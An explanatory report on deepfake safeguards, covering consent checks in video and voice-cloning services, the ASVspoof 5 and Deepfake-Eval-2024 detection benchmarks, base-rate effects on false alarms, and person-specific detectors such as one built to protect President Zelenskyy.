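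Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from such results, and its report doesn't give the number of people imitated. But OpenAI did not dispute the outcome, replying that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Ben Colman, who heads Reality Defender, thought a bright tenth-grader could have found the same tools. However difficult the imitation was, the check was weakest for people with plenty of public footage, who had the most reason to want it.

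By March 2026 OpenAI had also added a much simpler form of consent, which required nothing from the person in the photograph. Users could upload photographs of family and friends once they declared that those people had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company applied stricter limits to videos made from these photographs and always marked them when users shared them.

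The app didn't last long enough to show whether a stronger check would have worked. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close it to save computing power and focus on other products. The app and website closed on 26 April, with the developer service due to follow on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The consent failures may have made the decision easier, but Axios doesn't give them as a reason.

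Caixin Global (2026) reported that ByteDance halted the global release of its Seedance model in March amid copyright disputes with film studios.

### Tick-boxes, statements and random sentences

Many voice services asked for far less than Sora did. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a review of six voice-cloning products, summarised in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* IT Brew (2025) reported that Consumer Reports' researchers could clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo after ticking a box or making a similar declaration. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), these four products had no technical way to make sure the speaker had agreed.

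The other two did somewhat better. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports found that this too was easy to bypass. Resemble AI's safeguards also had gaps. The review describes the products as they were in early 2025, and some companies may have changed their checks since.

A tick-box shows only that the user is willing to claim permission, and it doesn't involve the person being copied. It may deter a careless user, and it gives the service grounds to close an account if the claim was false.

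In a stronger check, the service asks the speaker to read a sentence it chooses at that moment, then compares the voice with the recording to be cloned. Like the random digits in the Zhejiang bank trial, this stops someone who replays an old recording but not necessarily someone with a good voice clone. A service can be stricter than that bank's app, for instance by also looking for signs of synthetic speech, but the random sentence alone doesn't prove that the owner of the voice is speaking.

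Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard quoted by Ostrovsky, favours verifying the user's identity instead. A forger who has shown a passport is easier to find afterwards, even if nobody stopped the forgery. But users would lose their anonymity, which satirists and dissidents may need for legitimate videos.

Some services also refuse pictures of famous people. HeyGen's researchers compared Avatar V with OmniHuman 1.5 in all 70 cases and with Kling O3 Pro in 69, but with Seedance 2.0 in only 45 and with Veo 3.1 in 40, a difference HeyGen attributes to services that reject celebrities' likenesses. Such a filter needs no consent form, but it has to recognise the person, so it probably gives little protection to a scientist who is well known only within one field.

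### What a check can do when open models have none

The services carry out all these checks, so anyone who runs a model outside its service avoids them. HeyGen requires customers to verify that the person shown has agreed, but its own researchers ran the same model on people from public online videos. Someone who downloads an open model can likewise run it without any consent check.

That matters because open models are not clearly worse. The open model LongCat 1.6 beat three commercial systems in its makers' comparison and lost clearly only to OmniHuman-2.0. A forger turned away by a careful service can therefore still make a video that many viewers would prefer to one from a 2025 commercial system. Open models require more skill and suitable hardware, which probably discourages people who act on impulse, such as a student who wants to embarrass a teacher, but this is a much smaller obstacle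 for a fraud ring that expects to earn millions.

Checks can still limit the harm from the most convenient tools. They create records that investigators can use, and OpenAI kept tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Checks also mean that a person who is copied has someone to complain to. People can ask HeyGen to remove their likeness at any time, but it can remove only what is on its own platform. If a copy was made with an open model, there may be no company to ask.

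## ASVspoof 5: detecting cloned speech in a controlled competition

Consent checks can't stop a forger who runs an open model, so the target often has to rely on someone recognising the fake after it appears. ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015, is the main public test of programs that try to detect fake speech. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, the technology behind voice logins. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the first competition covered synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 one covered replayed recordings. In the first four competitions, most of the genuine speech came from about 100 people in a sound-damped studio.

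The fifth competition, ASVspoof 5, took place in 2024 and attracted 53 teams. Its organisers, a different group from the Zhejiang team, wrote three papers about it, all titled *ASVspoof 5*. Wang, Delgado and colleagues summarised the results (2024), explained how they had put the recordings together (2025), and analysed the results in full (2026).

### How the organisers built the test

The genuine speech came from volunteers who had read audiobooks at home or in an office, using their own microphones. The organisers chose nearly 2,000 of them and put 400 in the training set, 785 in a development set for adjusting the detectors and 737 in the final test. Outside experts in speech synthesis made the fakes with 32 methods. Teams could study 16 of these in advance, and the other 16 appeared only in the final test. That test had about 139,000 genuine clips and 542,000 fakes.

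The experts had one of three amounts of each target's speech: up to 30 seconds from the session that supplied the voice login's stored sample, about 30 seconds from other sessions, or about 20 minutes. The organisers had tried amounts from ten seconds upwards and kept these three because they gave substantially different results against a trial voice login. The error rates below combine all three, so they don't show how much a forger gains from having 20 minutes of speech instead of 30 seconds.

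Some of the experts also tuned their fakes to defeat detectors. Five contributors could submit samples to a set of stand-in detectors, see the error rates and adjust their methods. Three of them raised the error rates. Seven of the 16 final methods also passed the fakes through a filter designed to mislead a detector, a voice login or both.

Finally, the organisers compressed most of the test clips, both genuine and fake. They used MP3 and other everyday formats, codecs for internet and mobile calls, a simulated phone line, and Encodec, a newer codec that uses a neural network to rebuild the sound.

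Teams could enter two tasks. In the detection task, a program gave each clip a score for how likely it was to be genuine. The organisers had in mind a forger who copies a voice from social media and posts a defamatory recording. In the login task, a system on a phone line had to accept genuine speech from the right person and reject fakes and other people's real voices.

### How a leading detector works

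The best detectors start with a large network already trained on huge amounts of genuine speech, usually by filling in stretches of sound that its developers had hidden. The network turns each clip into features, lists of numbers that describe each short stretch of the recording. A smaller program, the classifier, converts the features into a single score. Teams train the classifier and adjust the network on clips labelled genuine or fake, with noise, echo and compression added so that the detector learns to handle poor recordings.

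Most leading teams ran several such systems and averaged their scores. If three systems give a genuine clip scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so the third system's mistake has less effect. Averaging helps only if the systems make different mistakes. The winner of the detection task with unrestricted training data combined six systems.

For the login task, leading teams combined detectors with a program that recognises the speaker. Teams used up to 12 detectors but only one or two speaker-recognition programs, and the organisers concluded from this that improving detection would help more than improving speaker recognition.

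### Results with restricted and unrestricted training data

Each task had two sets of rules. Under the restricted rules, teams could train their detectors only on the competition's own recordings. Under the unrestricted rules, they could also use pretrained networks and other recordings, as long as these didn't overlap with the final test. The organisers also tested baseline systems built on designs that had done well in earlier competitions.

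| System | EER, detection task | EER, login task |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines, restricted data | 29.1% and 36.0% | 28.8% |
| Best entry, restricted data | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Best entry, unrestricted data | 2.6% | 4.3% |

In the login task, the EER is the error rate when a system is set to reject the right person, accept other people and accept fakes equally often. The table gives the best results among teams that submitted the scores needed to calculate it. The organisers ranked teams in that task by another measure, and the overall winner did not submit these scores.

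The baseline figures compare well with having no detector in some cases, but in the login task the baseline detector added little. The organisers tested an ordinary speaker-recognition program with no anti-spoofing, and its EER was 5% when impostors used their own voices and 32% when they used fakes.

The restricted rules made the task hard because all eight methods in the training set were zero-shot cloning systems that turn text into speech, while the final test also included programs that convert a recording of one person into another's voice and an old synthesiser that joins snippets of speech. A pretrained network already represents genuine speech in detail, so a detector that uses one depends less on the traces of those eight methods. One team entered a system without a pretrained network under both sets of rules and had an EER of 9.2% each time, which placed it second under the restricted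 rules and 26th under the unrestricted ones.

Some of the advantage may be specific to this test. Many pretrained networks were trained on LibriSpeech, a collection taken from the same volunteer audiobook project as the competition's recordings. The organisers removed speakers who appeared in both, but the networks had still been trained on that kind of recording.

### Which fakes and codecs caused most errors

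Under the restricted rules, fakes from the old snippet-joining synthesiser were the hardest to detect. The two baselines had EERs of 60% and 64% on them, which means they tended to rate these fakes as more genuine than real speech. Each snippet is real speech by the target, so it probably lacks the traces that the detectors had learned to detect.

People would have found these fakes easier to spot, because the joins are audible. A simpler synthesiser of the same kind, in the development set, produced baseline EERs of about 79%. A program that only estimates sound quality separated that synthesiser's fakes from genuine speech with an EER of 1.8%. Sun and colleagues describe another study in which listeners correctly flagged some robotic clips that detectors missed. An organisation shouldn't ignore an obvious fault in a recording just because a detector classified the recording as genuine.

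Entries with unrestricted training data were good at detecting speech from the snippet-joining synthesiser. The fakes they detected least reliably came from YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning system from 2022 that was not the newest in the test.

The filters designed to mislead detectors were also effective. For one cloning system, the better baseline's EER rose from 16% to 50% after the fakes went through one of these filters. That filter was designed to fool that type of detector, so this is close to a worst case. The filters affected leading entries with unrestricted data much less, though filtered fakes were generally still harder to detect than others.

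Encodec caused the most errors of any codec, whether used alone or after MP3, followed by the codecs that reduce speech to telephone bandwidth. The organisers used an error score that is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for one that accepts everything. On speech compressed with Encodec, the best entry with restricted data scored 0.35 and the next best 0.55. With unrestricted data, the top three entries all scored below 0.2.

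Ordinary compression can also make detection less accurate. The better baseline had an EER of 1.2% on uncompressed fakes from XTTS, another cloning system, and 11.2% on clips that had gone through the various codecs.

Codecs like Encodec are a particular problem because they rebuild genuine speech with the same kind of neural network that many synthesisers use, which leaves similar traces. The organisers warn that software that cleans up speech with a neural network might leave them too. A press office that removes noise from an official's genuine statement could therefore make a detector more likely to classify it as fake.

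### Why a good score can mislead

A detector can score well by learning incidental features of the recordings instead of signs that the speech is fake. The organisers found five possible shortcuts of this kind in their own material: the peak volume, the average energy, the total length, and the length of the silence at the start and at the end. Two of the three methods they examined closely always set the loudest point to the same level, while the third left shorter silences than real speakers did. A detector could exploit these differences without analysing the voice, but one that relied on volume would fail as soon as a forger's software used another volume setting.

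The organisers evened out the volume, trimmed the silences at random and cut the clips to between four and ten seconds. Afterwards, genuine and fake clips in the final test were almost identical on all five measures. The organisers left the training set as it was, to encourage teams to deal with shortcuts themselves. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) describes how one team analysed the data for possible biases before building its detectors.

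Detectors may still rely on unknown shortcuts after the known ones are removed. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) points out that you can't tell from a low EER what a detector has picked up. Many speech generators first produce an intermediate representation of the sound and then convert it to audio, and either stage can leave traces that a detector could use.

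The EER also assumes an ideal threshold, which the organisers can find only because they know which clips are fake. A real user has to set the threshold in advance. To see how the entries would do then, the organisers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine clip. For scores on a standard scale, where 0 means that the evidence is balanced and higher scores favour genuine speech, the right threshold is

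−ln[(0.95 × 1)/(0.05 × 10)] = −ln 1.9 ≈ −0.64

The winning detector, which had the lowest equal error rate in the competition, gave scores from 0 to 1. At a threshold of −0.64, it would therefore have accepted every fake as genuine.

The fault was easy to correct, and the rules hadn't required scores on the standard scale. Converting each score *y* to ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] turns 0.1 into about −2.2, which is below the threshold. The detector worked well after this conversion. The third-placed entry needed no correction. An organisation that buys a detector should therefore ask how many fakes it misses and how many genuine clips it flags at the threshold the organisation will use.

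### New generators, phone lines and other languages

After the competition, the organisers invited the five best teams in the unrestricted detection task to run the same detectors on other recordings, and four accepted.

| Test recordings | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, sent over phone networks | 13.1 to 25.6% |
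| ASVspoof 2021, compressed | 10.6 to 14.9% |
| Real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from the internet | 6.9 to 14.7% |

The error rates rose even though most of these fakes came from older technology. The detectors had partly adapted to the recordings and fakes in ASVspoof 5, so they could do worse on either older or newer material.

The phone line seems to have had little effect on detection in this test. The 2021 phone recordings used the same kinds of fakes as the 2019 set, and the detectors' error rates were similar on both. But the detectors already made many errors on the 2019 recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how much a phone line would harm a detector that had been working well.

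Detection programs did worse on newer generators. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight ready-made programs, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten generators released between 2023 and 2025. The best program had an EER of 29.0%, and four had 47% or more, which is close to guessing or worse. Of the two programs trained on ASVspoof 5, one was the best of the eight and the other had an EER of 51.5%. On the hardest generator, which converts one person's speech into another's voice, no program had an EER below 41%.

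These were programs that anyone can download, not the winning entries from ASVspoof 5, and they analyzed at most four seconds of each clip. A good commercial detector might do better. Still, the result agrees with the Zhejiang study, in which two detectors that did well on ASVspoof recordings made many more errors on new clones.

The effects of compression and noise in *VoxENES 2026* are harder to interpret because Sharma and Wang altered only the fake clips. MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%, while reducing the fakes to telephone bandwidth raised it only to 29.5%. Adding strong noise lowered it to 17.4%. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but the detector could also have used the noise itself to identify fakes, since every noisy clip in that comparison was fake. A fair test would treat both kinds of clip alike,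 as the ASVspoof organisers did.

Detectors trained on English can also do badly in other languages, although the test recordings usually differ in other ways too. The organisers trained one detector on seven combinations of recordings from three ASVspoof competitions, all in English. On one Mandarin test set, its EER was at least 24% with every combination. On another set from the same Mandarin competition, the best version had an EER of 5.9%. Mandarin alone therefore can't explain the high error rate, and the kinds of fakes and recording conditions probably matter at least as much. An official who speaks a language with few training recordings has more reason to doubt a detector's published score, which may come only from English tests.

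### What retraining restores, and how long it takes

Detectors can recover much of their accuracy if their makers retrain them on fakes from newer generators. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, cites an earlier study in which a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 23.8% on SpeechFake, a newer collection with speech from dozens of generators. The same type of detector had an EER of 3.5% when trained on SpeechFake.

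This is close to the best case, because the training and test clips came from the same collection. On another test set, ML-ITW, changing the training data lowered a detector's EER from 49.4% to 27.7%, which is still too high for most uses. *Teffic-Audio*, a 2026 paper on general speech detectors, notes that evidence is still limited on how to build one that works in varied conditions.

More training data doesn't always help. When the organisers trained their detector on ASVspoof 5 alone, its EER on 14 test sets combined was 15.2%. Adding the 2015 recordings lowered it to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 recordings as well raised it to 14.1%. Retraining a detector on new fakes can also change how well it detects older ones. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, an update to a speech generator raised the error rates of existing detectors, although the sound quality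 stayed about the same. After retraining, a detector could recognise the updated generator's speech, but its accuracy on older fakes depended on the recordings used for retraining, so its makers would have to test it on those fakes again.

Public competitions are too slow to keep up with new generators. Eighteen teams spent two and a half years preparing the recordings for ASVspoof 5, and Wang and colleagues published the full results in a journal in April 2026, nearly two years after the competition. The 2026 ImageCLEF contest, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), speeds this up by having teams make fakes to test each other's detectors. Teams don't know in advance which generators their rivals will use, so a detector that fits one family of generators too closely fails on the others.

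A company can probably retrain its detector much faster than researchers can organise a competition, at least when a new generator is publicly available. If a forger uses a private or modified system, the company may have no examples until the fakes are circulating. A press office that has to answer a fake statement the same day can't wait for a retrained detector, so it also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the clip sounds, such as the speaker's diary or the original recording of the event.

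## Deepfake-Eval-2024: detecting fakes collected from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on videos, recordings and pictures that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake, whereas the ASVspoof organisers controlled what their test contained by commissioning their own fakes. Free detectors that had done very well in older tests were about as accurate as guessing on the 2024 material.

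Most of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 dataset came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked media for signs of AI. Journalists and fact-checkers could use it from April 2024, and the general public from September. Users uploaded files, sent links or tagged the service's account on X, and the researchers added posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had flagged. People rarely ask a service to check a clip they can judge for themselves, so the dataset probably has a higher share of hard cases than social media as a whole.

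The researchers removed duplicates and any images or videos without a realistic face. That left 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio (some of it from the same videos) and 1,975 images. The material came from 88 websites and includes 52 languages, but nearly 79% of it is in English.

Seven people, three experienced and four interns, labelled the items. They looked for the original source using reverse image searches or quote searches, read published fact-checks, and watched for signs of fakery such as lips out of sync with the speech. They left out any item they couldn't identify as real or fake.

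Voices were harder to label, because a skilled impressionist can sound like a clone. If the sources didn't show whether a recording was real, the team labelled it fake only if something in it was implausible and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. This rule favours fakes that commercial detectors already catch, so the audio results probably overstate those detectors' accuracy.

### How far the scores fell

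Chandra and colleagues tested three free detectors for each medium. They then retrained these detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Hive and Reality Defender, in the versions available in December 2024. The table gives AUCs, and the first two columns of figures are averages.

| Medium | Free detectors, older tests | Free detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best free detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
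|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Deepfake-Eval-2024 reports that detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Its results for individual detectors match the audio and image figures but show a drop of only about 41% for video. Even the smaller drop removed about nine tenths of the video detectors' advantage over chance.

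Retraining restored much of the accuracy for video and audio, but only on clips from the same year and sources as the retraining clips.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that commercial detectors perform better mostly because they have better training data. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) supports this for images. Its simple detectors, built on standard pretrained vision models, did nearly as well as the commercial ones. About 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial image detector were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

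The best commercial detectors correctly classified about 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would get at least 90% right, but they didn't test analysts against the detectors. They had a second person check a tenth of the items and found that the labels differed for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were about whether to call an item "unknown", and one person chose "real" and the other "fake" in at most 2.1% of cases.

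Two people can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The analysts could also look for the original recording, while the detectors had only the file. The analysts' advantage may come as much from this research as from skill at spotting fakes.

### How video detectors work

A typical detector of fake faces samples frames from a video, finds the face in each one and crops around it. A pretrained network and a classifier then score each crop, much as in the leading speech detectors. They learn to recognise traces such as the seam where a swapped face meets the rest of the head, and the regular pattern that many generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size.

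Frame-based detectors score each frame separately and average the results. Temporal detectors analyse frames in sequence, so they can also pick up flicker or unnatural movement. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, found that most of the useful evidence was in single frames.

Social media platforms shrink and compress uploads. This removes fine detail, which holds many of the traces of manipulation, and adds new patterns to real and fake clips alike. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) tested free detectors on a large set of modern face swaps in still images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reproduces some of its results. Shrinking the images lowered the AUC of the detector that had been best on the originals from 0.86 to 0.36, so it tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real pictures.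 Another detector's AUC rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83. The effect of shrinking therefore depends on which traces a detector relies on.

A detector that averages its scores across frames can miss a fake when only part of the clip is altered. Suppose it scores 32 frames, gives 0.9 to the four fake ones and 0.1 to the 28 genuine ones, and flags a video if the average exceeds 0.5. The average is (4 × 0.9 + 28 × 0.1)/32 = 0.2, so the detector doesn't flag the video. A similar problem arises when one face in a group is fake. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and retraining reduced that gap only to 17%.

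A detector that analyzes only the face will miss a forged banner behind the speaker. Accuracy was 17% lower on videos with changes outside the face than on other videos. After retraining, the gap grew to 35%, probably because the detectors had improved mainly on the other videos.

Many newer generators create the whole scene, so their videos have no seam around the face for detectors to find. Two of the free detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from such generators. Retraining narrowed this gap to 5%, which suggests that the detectors had been trained on too few such videos.

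Even the retrained audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Many errors had no cause that a person could see or hear, so detectors can also misjudge a clean, well-lit clip in English.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2024

Three kinds of newer test bear on this: circulating political fakes, a 2026 detector on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos themselves, and clips from current generators.

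For *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues collected political images and videos that had spread on social media, mostly in the United States, between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of 0.74 on the videos. The table gives results for two commercial tools and GPT-5, a 2025 chatbot model from OpenAI. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

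| Tool | AUC on videos | Fakes accepted as real (of 141) | Genuine videos flagged as fake (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 0.78 | 93 | 3 |
| AI or Not | 0.59 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 52 | 2 |

The paper's text describes Hive's main error as flagging genuine videos as fake, but its figures are consistent only with Hive mainly mistaking fake videos for genuine ones. Since 82% of the videos were fake, a program that called every video fake would have been right more often than any of these tools.

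GPT-5's lead may not mean it is better at analysing pictures. Lin and colleagues point out that paid chatbots can draw on current information from the internet, and many of these fakes had already been reported in the news. Such a tool may do worse on a fake that appeared an hour ago. The false-alarm figures are also rough, because they are based on only 32 genuine videos.

Commercial tools did much better on political images. Four of the nine had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.96, so the difficulty is mainly with video.

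Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, and tested its product on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos. BitMind runs an open competition that pays some participants for fakes that fool the current detectors and others for detectors that catch them, then uses the results to retrain its own. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.85). The best commercial result from December 2024 was 0.79, so the gain over sixteen months was small at most, on fakes that were old by then.

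The same BitMind model had an AUC of 0.92 on clips that researchers had made with video generators, 0.10 higher than on circulating clips. The free detectors' drop in 2024 was much larger, at 0.38. This suggests that the gap has narrowed for companies that keep collecting new fakes, although their detectors still make many errors on circulating video.

Detectors quickly become less accurate if nobody updates them. Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute built one with an AUC above 0.998 on the fakes of the time. The share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30% when they tested it on techniques from six months later. BitMind's detector did better on newer fakes after an update. On videos from recent generators, its November 2025 version scored 0.86, and its April 2026 version, which had trained on clips from those generators, scored 0.94.

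The free detectors tested in *DF26*, a September 2026 study, had no such updates and did poorly on recent fakes. The study used silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, 271 of them real and 2,420 made by seven recent generators. Nine detectors had been trained on a standard collection of face manipulations from 2019. The best had an AUC of 0.70, down from 0.90 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, and most were close to 0.5. People caught 53% of the fakes.

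Retraining the best detector on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo, raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data (Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6). Its AUC on a fourth, Kling 3.0, stayed at 0.70. Retraining on clips from a different generator lowered the average AUC. Detector makers can't easily predict which new examples will help, so they need samples from as many generators as possible. *MNW benchmark* (2025) describes such a collection, which Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human-rights organisation Witness are assembling. It has more than 50,000 items, and they regularly add more from new models.

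### When most clips are real

About half the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are fake. The share is probably far smaller among all the clips that a platform or a press office might check, so more of the clips a detector flags there would be real.

Suppose someone checks 10,000 clips, 1% of them fake, with a detector that misclassifies 10% of real clips and 10% of fake ones. It catches 90 of the 100 fakes but also flags 990 of the 9,900 real clips, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. If half the clips were fake, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

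The next table repeats the calculation using the error rates measured for the BitMind detector on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos. At its standard threshold, the detector caught 58% of fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of genuine clips as fake. At a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of genuine clips, it caught 24% of fakes.

| Detector | Fakes caught (of 100) | Genuine clips flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are right |
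|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| BitMind, standard threshold | 58 | about 1,360 | 4% |
| BitMind, strict threshold | 24 | 99 | 19% |

Even with the strict threshold, four out of five alarms would be false, and three quarters of the fakes would go undetected. Clips that nobody has questioned may be easier to judge than those in Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the real error rates could be lower, but they would have to be much lower before an alarm alone was good evidence.

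A detector's alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect the clip, for instance because it came from a new anonymous account and shows the speaker in a city she wasn't in that day. An opponent's accusation is a much weaker reason for suspicion, since an opponent may call a damaging clip fake, or an embarrassing one real, regardless of the truth.

### When a genuine statement is called fake

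For a public figure, false alarms can be as harmful as missed fakes. Anyone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can run it through several detectors and publish only the result that suits them. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine clips and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine clip is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a single tool's false-alarm rate can be much higher than 10%. AI or Not flagged 19 of the 32 genuine political videos.

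A speaker can also exploit doubt about whether recordings are real by disowning a genuine one, which researchers call the liar's dividend. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"; Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on the Greek site Techblog, describes genuine videos that people rejected as AI-generated, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

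Politicians can sometimes gain support from voters by calling a story about a scandal fake. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this excuse in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. It raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had seen a video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became common, so the excuse may work better against video now.

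*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter commentary, criticises remarks that French president Emmanuel Macron made on 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France. He accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest but didn't identify the images. Fake images may well have circulated, so his remarks aren't evidence that he was dismissing real ones. But nobody can test a claim about unidentified images, and it casts doubt on authentic footage of the same events. An official who disowns a recording should therefore identify the exact clip and say what is wrong with it.

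Detectors have played only a small part in exposing political fakes. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, reviewed the national elections of 2024 and found that, with few exceptions, journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users had identified the fakes. Her evidence comes from fakes that were exposed, so we can infer little from it about those that went unnoticed. Still, her finding is consistent with how Chandra and colleagues labelled their collection, looking for the source before examining the file.

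People who speak in public can make that search easier. An organisation can keep the full recording of every speech and interview, publish it promptly on its own website with the date and place, and note who else was recording. A journalist who receives a doubtful ten-second clip can then compare it with the original. This settles whether someone has altered a real speech, but not whether the speaker said something at an unrecorded private meeting. For that, the organisation needs witnesses, a diary, or perhaps a detector trained on the speaker's own recordings.

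## Defences built from a speaker's own recordings: the Zelenskyy detector and what followed

A large public archive gives a forger material, but it also records how the real person looks, talks and moves. General-purpose detectors search a clip for traces of the generator, whereas a person-specific detector compares the clip with genuine recordings of the person it appears to show. According to *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025), such methods exploit the fact that the person talking in a fake isn't the person on screen.

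In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues built an early version of this defence from expressions and head movements that tend to go together when a particular person speaks. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A fake Obama driven by an impersonator's movements will probably smile without tilting his head up.

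The method needs several hours of video of each person. *Watch Those Words* (2021) points out that it doesn't work against lip-sync fakes, which change only the mouth in a genuine video, so the head and the rest of the face move as they did in the original. The paper proposes analysing a person's gestures together with their words, using a transcript as well as the video.

### The Zelenskyy detector

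In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy admitted defeat and surrendered. The forgery was crude and Zelenskyy had warned people to expect one, so it was soon exposed. Boháček and Farid expected better fakes, so in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) they extended the earlier method to gestures. They collected 506 minutes of genuine video: 207 of press briefings, 161 of Zelenskyy talking in an armchair, 91 of public addresses and 47 of him in a bunker.

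In each video frame, the software takes 20 measurements of the face and head, such as how far the inner eyebrows rise and how wide the mouth is. It takes another 12 from the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. It then calculates how closely each of the 496 possible pairs of measurements rises and falls together over ten seconds. Zelenskyy's hands tend to move when he nods, so the correlation between these movements is strong. It would be close to zero for an impostor who nods with still hands.

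Finally, a classifier learns the range that these 496 numbers cover in genuine clips and flags any clip that falls outside it. Training it requires no fakes, so its developers don't need to know which generator a forger will use.

The table shows the percentage of ten-second clips that each version classified correctly. The last row is for a general-purpose detector that won a large competition in 2020. It judged whole videos rather than clips.

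| What the detector used | Seven other world leaders | Genuine Zelenskyy | Three lip-sync fakes | The surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 91.7 | 94.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| Arms | 77.4 | 95.0 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| Face, head and arms | 100.0 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| General-purpose detector | 73.1 | 93.5 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

Combining the face with the arms made the biggest difference on the lip-sync fakes, which a company had made for the study. Nearly half of the 496 correlations link the face or head to the arms. A lip-sync fake keeps the nods and gestures of the original video, so the detector probably picked up a mismatch between the new mouth movements and the original arm movements.

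The detector worked best when it combined many correlations. With ten chosen at random, it typically recognised only 8% of the clips of fakes and other leaders as not being Zelenskyy. With the 20 most useful ones it recognised 63%, and with all 496 it recognised 99.9%. A forger who copied only Zelenskyy's nod would therefore gain little.

Boháček and Farid had little deepfake footage to test on. The lip-sync fakes totalled two minutes, and the surrender video lasted one minute, which is only six separate ten-second stretches. Most of the other test clips were genuine videos of other people, used as stand-ins for impostors.

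The 97.1% for genuine clips is probably too optimistic as well. Boháček and Farid cut the video into overlapping clips and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. If each clip shared five seconds with the clip before it and five with the clip after, as they describe, about 96% of the test clips shared footage with at least one training clip (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). But they report 157,752 clips from 506 minutes, or about five for each second of video, so the overlap was probably much greater.

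The detector's training data therefore covered almost everything in the test, including the rooms and the mood of the day. Boháček and Farid warn that mannerisms depend on the setting, and that a leader may be more formal in an address than in an interview. Genuine speeches in unfamiliar settings could set off more false alarms.

Even at the measured false-positive rate of 2.9%, a user would have to consider a recording as a whole. A genuine ten-minute speech contains 60 ten-second clips, and the detector would wrongly flag one or two of them on average.

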